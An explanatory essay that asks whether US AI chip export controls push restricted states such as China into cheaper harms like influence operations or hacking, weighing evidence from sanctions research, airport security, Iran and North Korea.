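# Do compute restrictions displace AI risk into cheaper channels such as influence operations?

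## What compute restrictions do and what displacement would mean

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. A compute restriction is a rule that limits who may buy, rent or use the advanced chips that supply it. The best-known example is the export controls that the United States placed on China on October 7, 2022, to keep Chinese organisations from getting the chips most useful for AI. One worry about such rules is that a state cut off from the chips will turn to harmful activities that need few of them. It might run influence operations, which are covert, coordinated attempts to shift opinion, usually through fake accounts or outlets. It might plant material where AI systems will train on it or retrieve it, which is called data poisoning. It might also misuse open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, or put more effort into hacking. Each of these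 is a channel, meaning a way for a state to do harm with AI or to AI systems.

### Why states restrict chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training determines their values. The developer feeds the model text or images, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats. Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Each answer from the finished model takes more arithmetic. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a service with millions of users needs many copies, and Sastry and colleagues judge that most AI compute is used to run models.

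Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. Those chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users. A state without chips therefore struggles to build a leading model, and even if it gets a copy of one, it struggles to use it widely.

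Data and algorithms matter as much to the result, and a government could in principle restrict them, but they can be copied with almost no effort. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips are easier to restrict because each does one job at a time and whoever holds it can keep others from using it. Officials can also count chips and check their performance. A large cluster needs tens of megawatts of power and a large building, so it is hard, though not impossible, to hide. One company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so regulators have few suppliers to watch. The restrictions can also be narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. The American rules have since widened. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*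 (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the latest change, which extends the rules to foreign data centres that sell significant compute to Chinese companies.

All of that makes chips convenient to police, but it doesn't show that harm is proportional to chips. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute being a bottleneck for frontier research doesn't make it a good proxy for the risk of weaponisation. If a lot of harm needs little compute, restricting compute will at best leave that harm unchanged.

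### The displacement claim

Displacement occurs when a government's restriction on one harmful channel causes another to grow, which is worse than leaving the harm in that second channel unchanged. The reasoning behind it is simple and reasonable. A state has an aim, such as weakening a rival, that several channels serve to some degree. A restriction makes one channel more expensive without changing the price of the others, so the state shifts effort to them.

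Airport security offers a precedent for displacement outside AI. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and an early study found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. The economists Enders and Sandler later looked at other kinds of attack as well. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders found that terrorists had replaced hijackings with other types of attack roughly one for one, so counting only hijackings overstated the policy's success. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) extends the point to AI regulation, predicting that risk will move from regulated to unregulated domains and from visible actors to opaque ones. That mechanism is theoretical, and a terrorist group can switch targets much more easily than a government can switch between building data centres and producing propaganda.

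An early form of the displacement claim for compute appears in Sastry and colleagues, who on the whole favour governing AI through chips. They warned that "squeezing one part of the supply chain puts pressure on other parts." In context, they meant pressure that pushes a state towards large numbers of lower-grade chips and a supply chain free of American involvement, which are both ways of getting compute. People often read the warning as a prediction about displacement, but a separate passage comes closer to one. There they concede that controls on compute cannot reliably reach the modest hardware on which small but dangerous models run. It is easy to infer the displacement claim from the two passages together, since one describes pressure on a state and the other an outlet that controls don't reliably cover. But Sastry and colleagues did not themselves say that a state short of chips would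 turn to, for instance, influence operations.

*Semiconductor Grey-Zone Warfare*, from BISI, a small think tank, comes closer to claiming displacement. It lists influence operations among the activities for which there is more incentive as advanced chips become more valuable. But a stronger incentive does not show that the operations occurred, and the chips would be valuable with or without export controls.

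### Circumvention, retaliation and the baseline

Much of what people offer as evidence of displacement is something else, most often circumvention, which means getting the restricted thing, or the capability it gives, by another route. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Department of Justice case in which one smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips under falsified shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025. The buyers got the frontier compute they wanted instead of turning to a cheaper channel.

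Gomes nonetheless presents the case as support for a "displacement pattern", alongside the spread of downloadable models and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is about office workers evading their employers' rules, which tells us very little about states. The smuggling is evidence of a leak rather than of displacement. A smuggled chip means that the restriction prevented less harm than it seemed to, whereas displacement means extra harm somewhere else, so an analyst who counts the smuggling as both is counting one failure twice.

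Retaliation is harm done to the restricting state in response to a restriction, whether or not it replaces what the restricted state lost. After the 2022 controls, TIME reported a Chinese ambassador as saying, "We won't just swallow this," and China later restricted exports of raw materials that chipmakers need. Those limits hurt the restricting side without giving China any substitute for the missing compute. An assessment of a restriction should include the harm from retaliation. But a government might respond in the same way to a tariff or an arms sale, and it might stop once the dispute is settled, whereas displacement would continue for as long as compute stayed scarce. Some hostile acts, such as a burst of hacking shortly after a new rule, are hard to classify because they could be either retaliation or displacement.

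Measuring displacement also requires an estimate of what the state would have done in each channel without the restriction. China's drive for its own chip industry, for example, predates the controls. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in Chinese government money for semiconductors, over a period that begins in 2014, eight years before the controls. Only later spending above the earlier trend can count as an effect of the controls, and the same holds for fake accounts and intrusions since 2022.

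### Why theory does not give the sign

Reasoning alone can't settle whether compute restrictions displace risk into cheaper channels. More expensive compute makes those channels relatively more attractive, but it also reduces what a state's budget can buy, so the state may have less to spend on everything else, including those channels.

Suppose a state has a budget of 100 and spends 60 on frontier AI and 40 on all other channels. For simplicity, assume the 60 all goes to compute. Then the price of compute doubles. If the state gives up frontier AI, it frees 60 and could raise its spending on the other channels from 40 to as much as 100. If it tries to keep the same amount of compute, it needs 120, which is more than its whole budget, so it falls short of its target and has nothing left for the other channels.

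Between those extremes, a state that keeps a share *q* of its former compute pays 120*q* and has 100 − 120*q* left over.

| Share of former compute kept | Cost at the doubled price | Left for other channels | Change from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | +60 |
| 30% | 36 | 64 | +24 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 70% | 84 | 16 | −24 |
| 83% | 100 | 0 | −40 |

If restrictions double the price of compute, a state that cuts its use by more than half spends less on compute and can move the savings to other channels, such as influence operations. A state that makes a smaller cut has to take money from those channels to pay for its chips. Which of these happens depends on whether the state's demand for compute is elastic. The second case is plausible, because a government that believes frontier AI will decide its security will give up as little compute as it can, and governments of that kind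 are the ones that other governments restrict.

An export control differs from a price rise because it can limit how many chips a state buys without making them more expensive. If a watertight rule lets the state buy only half its former chips, at the old price, the state spends 30 and frees 30. Under the leaky rule in the table, smugglers and middlemen double the price, so a state that gets the same half spends 60 and frees nothing. Both rules deny the state the same amount of compute, but the watertight one leaves it more money for other channels. On this reasoning, better enforcement could produce more displacement, though the state might instead spend the money on a domestic chip industry, the response that Sastry and colleagues expected, or on something unrelated, such as roads.

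So far the other channels have needed no compute. Suppose instead that 10 of the 40 spent on them pays for compute. After the price of compute doubles, the same activity costs 50, and a state that still spends 40 in the same proportions gets only four fifths of what it had. The restriction then shrinks the cheap channels too. Some hacking already depends on compute in this way. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). A state could easily manage one such run, but thousands at once, against thousands of targets, would compete for chips with the state's other computing.

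The example also assumes a single budget, which may be its weakest point. Companies such as DeepSeek train China's leading models, and money they don't spend on chips doesn't reach an intelligence service unless somebody moves it there. If the budgets are separate, the 60 may never reach the other channels. The displacement argument would then rest only on motive. A government that expects to lose the AI race may value its other weapons more.

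The displacement rate, which is the extra harm in the other channels divided by the harm prevented in the restricted one, could therefore be positive, zero or negative. Determining which requires evidence about particular channels.

### Need, room and timing

Three checks help in assessing that evidence. One, the check of need, is whether a channel depends on the restricted compute. If it does, the restriction weakens the channel directly, and any growth has to happen despite that. If it doesn't, the channel is at least available for displaced activity.

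The answer goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If that pace held, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take under 3 × 10^24 in two years. Frontier models also take less compute than many people assumed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, according to a disclosure that accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

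If a state can get enough chips for one good training run, that is bad for compute restrictions, but somewhat less than it appears, because the state still lacks most of what a leading developer has. On Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about an H100's speed and utilisation, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in a little over two days. The company used the other 363 days for experiments and for serving users.

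One check for displacement is whether the channel had room to grow before the restriction. If a state could have doubled its fake accounts at trivial cost in 2021 and chose not to, neither money nor chips held it back, and freeing some of either should change little. The limit may have been a shortage of people who write convincing English, fear of exposure, or doubt that the accounts worked. Displacement is more plausible where the channel lacked resources that the restriction frees, such as skilled engineers. The check isn't conclusive, because a state's motives can change and lead it to expand a channel it had previously chosen not to.

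The timing check is whether the channel changed when the restriction did, and whether it changed more than it did elsewhere. The comparison with elsewhere matters more, because the chip controls of October 2022 came less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. From then on, every government, restricted or not, could generate fluent text in any language at little expense. One would therefore expect Chinese AI-written propaganda to rise after 2022 even without the controls. To count as evidence of displacement, the rise would have to exceed the one among states that had the same new tools and lost no access to chips.

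## Estimate substitution from past sanctions

The chip controls on China date only from 2022, but governments have restricted trade with their rivals for much longer, and research on how those rivals responded is the natural source for a displacement rate. Most of this research concerns trade in general rather than chips, and much of it concerns terrorism, so an analyst has to decide how much of it applies to chip controls.

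### One pressure, many responses

Most and Starr (1984), in *International Relations Theory, Foreign Policy Substitutability, and "Nice" Laws*, pointed out that similar pressures can lead to different acts at different times and in different states. Political scientists call this foreign policy substitutability. A state under sanctions might smuggle, hack, arm a militia, negotiate or do nothing. If a researcher counts only militia attacks and the state has turned to hacking, the sanctions will seem to have had no effect.

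Most and Starr also described the opposite problem, in which different causes lead to the same act. A state may hack more because of sanctions, but also because it has trained more hackers, because its targets run software with more flaws, or because someone hacked it first. More hacking after a sanction therefore doesn't show that the sanction caused it. Most and Starr also allowed for laws of international politics that are only "sometimes true", holding for some kinds of states but not others. This matters here because the effects of sanctions seem to differ a good deal between states.

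The sanctions studies relevant to compute each track only one or two of a state's harmful activities. An ideal study would track all of them, before and after a sanction.

### Export sanctions and cyberespionage

The closest of these studies to the compute question is about cyberespionage, the theft of secrets or technology through computer networks. In *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, Yoo and Lee (2026) asked whether states under export sanctions spy more on the states that impose them. They expected more spying because a state that can't buy a technology still wants it, and stealing it over a network is cheap, remote and easy to deny.

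Each case in Yoo and Lee's data is an ordered pair of states in one year, so Chinese spying on the United States in 2015 and American spying on China in 2015 are separate cases. The main model has 711,044 cases from 2001 to 2020. For each case, they used one database to count recorded espionage incidents and another to check whether the potential victim had export sanctions on the potential spy. They controlled for earlier spying within the pair, the spying state's cyber capacity, similarity between the two economies, internet use, strategic rivalry, armed conflict and democracy. They also controlled for the year, which removes the effect of any worldwide rise in hacking.

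Simply comparing pairs of states with and without sanctions would mislead, because governments impose sanctions on states they already distrust, sometimes because of their spying. Yoo and Lee therefore first predicted which pairs would have sanctions, using the previous year's sanctions, how similarly the two states vote in the UN General Assembly, how much one depends on the other for trade, and how democratic the pair is. The gap between that prediction and what happened, called the residual, should reflect whatever else drove the decision to impose sanctions, including hidden hostility. They then included both the residual and the sanctions in their model of spying, so that hidden causes would count towards the residual rather than the sanctions.

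The resulting coefficient on export sanctions is 0.927, with a standard error of 0.383. The model works in logarithms, so with other factors equal, a state under export sanctions has e^0.927, or about 2.53, times as many recorded incidents against the sanctioning state. The 95% interval for the coefficient is 0.927 ± 1.96 × 0.383, or 0.176 to 1.678, which corresponds to between about 1.2 and 5.4 times as many incidents.

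Yoo and Lee ran five other versions of the model. The multiples and intervals below follow from their coefficients and standard errors.

| Version of the model | Coefficient (standard error) | Multiple of recorded incidents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.927 (0.383) | 2.5 | 1.2 to 5.4 |
| Without the two-stage correction | 0.948 (0.334) | 2.6 | 1.3 to 5.0 |
| Without controls for the year | 0.798 (0.392) | 2.2 | 1.0 to 4.8 |
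| Only pairs with a realistic chance of conflict | 1.054 (0.397) | 2.9 | 1.3 to 6.2 |
| A different database of incidents | 0.672 (0.250) | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| Only cases with complete data | 0.940 (0.447) | 2.6 | 1.1 to 6.1 |

The estimate is stable, which is partly reassuring. The smallest and most precise figure comes from a different database, which covers more recent years and includes thefts by companies and other non-state hackers as well as governments.

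Most pairs of states have no recorded espionage, so a two-and-a-half-fold increase under sanctions adds almost no incidents. Strategic rivalry has a far larger coefficient than sanctions, 4.937, which corresponds to about 139 times as many incidents. In practice, the sanctions effect matters only between rivals, who would probably be spying on each other anyway.

### How far to trust the 153%

Yoo and Lee's sanctions variable is broader than export controls. It records only whether one state has export sanctions on another, so a ban on nearly all exports counts the same as a ban on a few advanced products. Yoo and Lee say later research would benefit from data on export controls alone. The variable also misses some controls. It lists China as a target of American export sanctions only from 2017, although the United States had restricted sales to China long before and in 2007 began requiring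 licences for more goods with military uses. China therefore counts as unsanctioned by the United States for 16 of the 20 years. That probably pushes the estimate down, since it puts a country that spies very actively in the comparison group.

Other weaknesses probably push the estimate up. The study compares different pairs of states more than it compares the same pair before and after a sanction. Researchers often add a fixed effect for each pair, which removes whatever is permanently unusual about a pair such as North Korea and the United States and leaves only changes over time. Yoo and Lee left these effects out because they can introduce bias when past events influence present ones. That is a reasonable concern, but without pair effects the sanctions variable can pick up hostility that the other variables miss.

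The most obvious possible confounder is rivalry. The model codes it as yes or no, so two rivals count as equally hostile in a calm year and in a crisis. Governments tend to impose sanctions when hostility is high. The rivalry coefficient is so large that a rise in hostility with a fifth of that effect, on the model's logarithmic scale, would produce the whole sanctions effect.

The two-stage method is meant to remove this kind of error. It works only if the factors used to predict sanctions affect spying solely through sanctions, which is doubtful for all three of Yoo and Lee's factors. States that vote against each other at the UN have reasons to spy on each other regardless of sanctions. Yoo and Lee themselves cite earlier research finding that lopsided trade makes a state more likely to steal. The third factor, last year's sanctions, may have prompted an intrusion that only shows up in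 this year's records.

Yoo and Lee read the residual's lack of statistical significance as a sign that hidden causes are not biasing the result. But its coefficient is 0.201 with a standard error of 0.741, which gives a 95% interval from about −1.25 to 1.65. That range is compatible with no bias or a great deal of it. The correction barely changes the estimate, from 0.948 to 0.927. There may have been little bias to correct, or the correction may have had little information to use, since sanctions usually last for years and last year's sanctions are the best predictor of this year's.

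The figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and made public, and Yoo and Lee accept that many stay secret. Secrecy on its own would mostly make the result less precise. But a government that has sanctioned a state probably watches that state's hackers more closely and accuses them more readily, so recorded incidents would rise even if actual spying didn't.

Yoo and Lee's history of Chinese spying on the United States allows a rough check of whether spying rose after export controls tightened, and the results are mixed. Recorded spying began to rise in 2006, a year before Washington tightened its controls, but the first major technology theft in the data came in 2008. Recorded spying fell sharply in 2016 while the controls were still in place, probably because Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had agreed in September 2015 that their governments would not support cyber theft of intellectual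 property. Some sceptics think the hackers only changed tactics. If the fall was real, the agreement had a more visible effect on Chinese spying than the export controls had. Yoo and Lee link later changes in China's targets to the sanctions that began in 2017 and the chip controls of 2022.

Even if the 153% figure is correct, it mainly measures circumvention, since Yoo and Lee describe cyberespionage as a way around export controls. Stolen technology, like smuggled chips, should therefore count only once, as a reduction in what the restriction prevented. Theft also recovers less for compute than in many other cases, because a stolen chip design can't run a model until someone manufactures the chip.

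### Attacks that recover nothing

A denial-of-service attack floods a server with traffic until it stops responding. Such an attack can't replace a lost technology, so it is a better test of whether sanctioned states retaliate.

In most cases, states don't respond to sanctions with more cyberattacks, though they may respond in other ways. Lutscher (2020), in *Censor & Contend*, found that attacks on the United States and the European Union did not rise after they threatened sanctions between 2008 and 2016, and rose after only a few of the sanctions they imposed. He measured attacks from internet traffic instead of news reports or public accusations, which captures failed and covert attacks and avoids much of the bias from counting only attackers who were caught.

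One exception was Russia in 2014, when attacks on American and European servers increased at the beginning of the Crimean crisis. In *Iranian Cyberattacks*, a short article on the same research, Lutscher says the attackers were probably patriotic groups and ordinary citizens rather than the Russian state, although he doesn't rule out government sponsorship. If he is right, angry citizens were retaliating, and no government had moved resources from one channel to another. It is also hard to separate anger about sanctions from anger about Crimea itself.

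In the 2021 version of his study, he still found no apparent pattern across all the sanctions. But when he looked only at sanctions against technologically advanced countries, he found that attacks on the United States rose systematically. China belongs in that group, so an analyst can't assume that the overall finding of no effect applies to the chip controls. The subgroup result deserves some suspicion, though, because a researcher who divides a sample in enough ways will usually find an effect somewhere.

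Lutscher has a plausible explanation for the general pattern. Cyberattacks are a poor substitute for conventional coercion because they are covert, temporary, hard to attribute and limited in the damage they do. A government that wants its rival to lift a sanction needs the rival to know who is causing the harm and to fear more of it.

This fits reasonably well with Yoo and Lee's finding. A sanctioned state may put effort into hacking that gets it something it lacks, but not into hacking that only annoys. The two studies can't establish this, however, because they also measure attacks differently, which may partly explain the contrast between them.

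### Sanctions and terrorism

There is more research on whether sanctions lead to terrorism, and most of it suggests they do. Choi and Luo (2013), in *Economic Sanctions, Poverty, and International Terrorism*, analysed 152 countries over three decades and found more international terrorism where there were sanctions. They argue that sanctions deepen poverty and resentment, and that some leaders then turn the resentment against foreigners. Heffington, in *Sanctions*, estimates that harsh sanctions lead to about four extra terrorist attacks inside the average sanctioned country in the year they begin, and that the effect fades steadily afterwards.

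In other studies, the effects of sanctions depend on the setting. Farzanegan and Gutmann (2025) used quarterly data from Iran for 2001 to 2020 and found that unexpected increases in the intensity of sanctions raised the risk of terrorism and civil disorder but lowered the risk of civil war. *The Blame Game* argues that freedom of expression determines where citizens direct their anger. They tend to blame their own government if the media are free, but otherwise leaders may be able to direct the hostility abroad. By contrast, McLean, Hinkkainen and colleagues argue that sanctions on states that shelter terrorist groups should shorten the groups' lives, and their results largely support this.

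Little of this applies to compute restrictions. In these studies, sanctions cause harm mainly by making people poorer, which leads some of them to turn to violence. A shortage of AI chips is a serious problem for laboratories, but it doesn't push households into hardship. The additional attacks that Heffington finds also occur in the sanctioned country itself, whereas the displacement claim is about harm to other states. The closest mechanism is leaders directing hostility abroad, because a government can use a chip ban for that purpose as easily as a trade embargo.

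### What the metal detectors changed

Research on airport security comes closer to the ideal of tracking many activities at once. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how different kinds of international terrorist attack varied with one another and how each changed when governments introduced new defences.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but that kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. The attacks that increased were substitutes for hijacking, while attacks on diplomats were a complement and declined with it. A single restriction can therefore displace harm into some channels and reduce it in others.

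A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates evidence on crime policy. Tighter security reduced hijackings by about 6.25 per unit of time and increased other attacks by about 6.8. If every attack counts the same, that is a displacement rate of about 1.1 other attacks for each hijacking prevented. The overall effect on hijackings and other attacks combined was not statistically significant.

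That displacement rate is high, but it is based on the number of attacks, not the harm they did. A hijacking can endanger hundreds of people at once, while a kidnapping usually threatens a few. If the average hijacking did three times as much damage as the average attack that replaced it, the rate weighted by harm would be below 0.4 instead of 1.1.

The direction of the shift is at least as informative as its size. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, from the University of Alabama, reports that hijackers favoured switching to other "logistically complex events such as kidnappings and hostage takings". Those attacks used similar skills and served the same end, bargaining with hostages. By analogy, a state that loses access to chips should first look for other ways to get compute or the models trained with it. Fake social media accounts are a distant substitute for a data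 centre because they require different people and achieve different things, so one would expect much less displacement into them than the airport figures suggest.

### Iran as a timing test

Averages over many states can hide the order of events, which is easier to see in a single country. Iran is the usual example of a state that responded to sanctions with cyberattacks. According to American prosecutors, Iranian hackers ran denial-of-service attacks on 46 US companies, mostly financial institutions, from late 2011 to mid-2013. Lutscher notes that such attacks are technically simple but can cost a bank several million dollars when its servers go down. The attacks on American banks looked like retaliation in kind, because sanctions on Iran's own banks and oil exports were tightening over the same period.

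Iran also had a reason to retaliate through computer networks that had nothing to do with trade. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Because Stuxnet and the tighter sanctions came so close together, the timing of the bank attacks doesn't show whether they were a response to Stuxnet, the sanctions or both.

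The end of the attacks is more useful evidence. They stopped in mid-2013, about two and a half years before the main sanctions ended in January 2016. Even the nuclear deal between Iran and the major powers was not concluded until July 2015. The timing fits diplomacy much better than sanctions relief, since serious negotiations began in 2013 and a government that hopes for a deal has good reason not to provoke the other side.

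The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. If sanctions alone had caused the earlier attacks on American banks, similar attacks should have followed. Iranian espionage continued, but no campaign against American banks returned on the earlier scale over the next two years, perhaps partly because the banks had better defences. When an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American forces, while the visible response online consisted largely of defaced websites.

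Iran's attacks on banks are therefore evidence of retaliation, but only weak evidence that sanctions caused them. The attacks did not replace any of the trade Iran had lost.

### North Korea as a timing test

North Korea is a better case for the displacement claim. The United States has restricted exports to it since 1955, and the UN Security Council added limits on missile-related goods in 2006. Yoo and Lee found little North Korean cyberespionage before 2013, apart from thefts of chemical safety data in 2007 and 2008 that had no clear connection to export controls.

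In 2013 the Security Council introduced a "catch-all" rule that let states block any item that might help North Korea's weapons programmes, even if it was on no list. North Korean technology theft escalated from that year, and by 2016 hackers had taken blueprints for the F-15 fighter and internal documents about nuclear power plants. The Council made the rule mandatory in 2016, and the same year North Korean hackers broke into South Korean defence companies and the shipbuilder Daewoo. There is also some evidence of motive, because in 2013 the country's leader, Kim Jong-un, called on his party to "break through the blockade".

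But much else changed at the same time. Kim had come to power only at the end of 2011, and the government had been investing heavily in its hackers since the early 2010s. Building a skilled force takes years, so the increase in 2013 may owe more to training that had already begun than to the new rule. North Korea was also under sanctions throughout the long quiet period and had strong reasons to steal technology, but it stole little until it had enough skilled hackers.

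Displacement looks most convincing in the theft of money. Sanctions cut into North Korea's legal export income, and stolen money replaced some of it. Yoo and Lee date the expansion into financial crime to the years after 2016. The timing doesn't fit perfectly even in this case, because the best-known bank theft, of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, happened in February 2016, a month before the Council made the catch-all rule mandatory.

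Cryptocurrency later became the main target. North Korean hackers stole $1.19 billion of it in 2024, about 50% more than in 2023, and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the 2025 total came from a single theft from the exchange Bybit in February, so the annual figures depend heavily on one or two large thefts.

The recent growth in North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts doesn't match the timing of the sanctions. The Security Council last tightened them substantially in December 2017, and enforcement has weakened since. Citing material from South Korea's intelligence agency, the Miami Herald (2026) reported that North Korea had imported more than seven times the refined petroleum that UN resolutions allow. Those imports circumvented the sanctions and weakened their effect while the thefts were increasing. The growth of cryptocurrency is a simpler explanation, since it gave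 the hackers far more to steal.

The pandemic is another possible cause besides sanctions. In The Asia Business Daily's *Third under Yoon Administration, First in Cyber Sector*, a South Korean official links North Korea's illegal activity to both stronger sanctions and the closure of its borders after COVID-19 appeared. North Korea chose to close them, which cut off trade that sanctions had still allowed. Hacking has also become easier or harder for everyone at different times. In *What Motivates Cyberattacks*, Schulze and Erdle compared worldwide attacks from 2000 to 2024 with the number of known software flaws and found a modest correlation, strongest when attacks lagged a year behind. Yoo and Lee's statistical model controls for worldwide changes like this, which isn't possible with data from only one country.

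Sanctions probably pushed North Korea towards stealing money by reducing its national income, though they don't explain the pace of the thefts since 2017. A state under chip controls loses access to a product but keeps most of its income, and as the earlier budget example showed, it may even have money left over that it would have spent on chips. The billions North Korea stole are therefore a poor guide to what China would do.

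### What carries over to compute restrictions

None of these sanctions studies measures influence operations. The nearest work, *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024), concerns the European Union's blocking of Russian state outlets. That blocking restricts the influence channel itself, so it can't show whether restricting something else pushes a state into that channel. The paper also warns that companies often comply more broadly than the law requires. In 1999, for example, an American satellite provider was unsure whether serving customers in Yugoslavia would break the rules. A variable that records only whether a sanction exists will miss differences in how much it restricts in practice.

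Analysts have to infer an estimate for influence operations from other activities. Influence operations have more in common with denial-of-service attacks than with espionage, since they are covert and recover neither the denied technology nor lost income. Lutscher's evidence suggests that sanctions usually produce no measurable change in denial-of-service attacks, with a possible exception for technologically advanced states. Zero is therefore a sensible starting estimate, and an analyst who departs from it should have evidence about the particular state.

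The evidence supports a higher estimate for cyberespionage. A reasonable range for a technologically capable rival runs from no increase to about Yoo and Lee's 153%. Their interval excludes zero, but it accounts only for chance, not for unmeasured hostility or closer scrutiny of sanctioned states. The top of the interval, 5.4 times, is a useful worst case. The lower half of the range seems more likely, though the treatment of China before 2017 is a reason not to be very confident of that.

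The range applies only to states that resemble those it was estimated from. A state needs an existing rivalry with the restricting government and a trained cyber force. North Korea did little while it lacked such a force, and most pairs of non-rivals have no recorded spying to multiply. The type of restriction also matters, because sanctions aimed at hacking itself may reduce it. Help Net Security's *Sanctions won't stop cyberattacks, but they can still "bite"* reports that a taskforce at RUSI, a London defence think tank, concluded that sanctions can make state-backed attacks slower, riskier and more expensive, especially when they hit the companies that supply hosting, technology and ways to move money. A chip control applies to few of those suppliers, so it would have a similar effect only on operations that need large amounts of compute.

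## Trace how China has responded to the chip controls

The American chip controls on China have been in force for four years, so analysts can study China's actual response instead of guessing at it from analogies such as trade embargoes and metal detectors. Nearly every recorded response is an attempt to get compute, or the capability it provides, by another route. A smaller share is retaliation against the United States.

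### What the controls withhold

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the controls, barred sales to China of chips above set performance levels, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. They did arithmetic about as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them within the limits until BIS changed the rules in October 2023. Nvidia's next version for China, the H20, was much slower. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision a few months later. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then let officials consider sales of some stronger chips, such as the H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal.

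The controls have loosened as well as tightened, so the timing check can use several dates. If a chip shortage pushes China into influence operations or hacking, those activities should have grown after October 2023 and slowed, with some delay, after January 2026.

Until November 2026, the rules mostly governed where chips went, with few limits on who used them, so a Chinese company that couldn't import an Nvidia chip could rent one in Malaysia. The Biden administration had planned a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it did not introduce a replacement for 18 months. In that time, according to a Reuters story in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

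The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close that gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will supply significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Officials will review applications for the data-centre licences case by case.

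Morrison Foerster give the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That equals about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was more than 2,000 times larger. At the speed assumed earlier for that fleet, 750 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about seven weeks to perform 10^24. The rule therefore makes frontier training abroad very hard without a licence but leaves plenty of compute for small models.

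The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. A company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected centres without triggering the licence requirement at any of them. This setup would be poor for training one large model, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it would be workable for serving users.

Bureau of Industry and Security officials justify the rule partly by listing "coordinated cyber-espionage" and "weaponized disinformation" among the activities that rented compute could support. They assume that compute aids these activities, so restricting it should reduce them. If they are right, the displacement rate is below zero. Oddly, the rule exempts the recommender systems that select what people see on social media, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat.

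### How large the deficit is

Epoch AI's most recent estimate, from October 2026, relies on customs records and on the fact that almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), the United States has acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and its share was 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% of the compute, roughly a seventh of the US share, but 18% of the chips, which implies that its average AI chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

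The gap in usable compute is probably smaller, because customs records show where a chip was delivered, not who uses it or where it ends up. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would count as Malaysian, and one later smuggled into China might not count as Chinese either.

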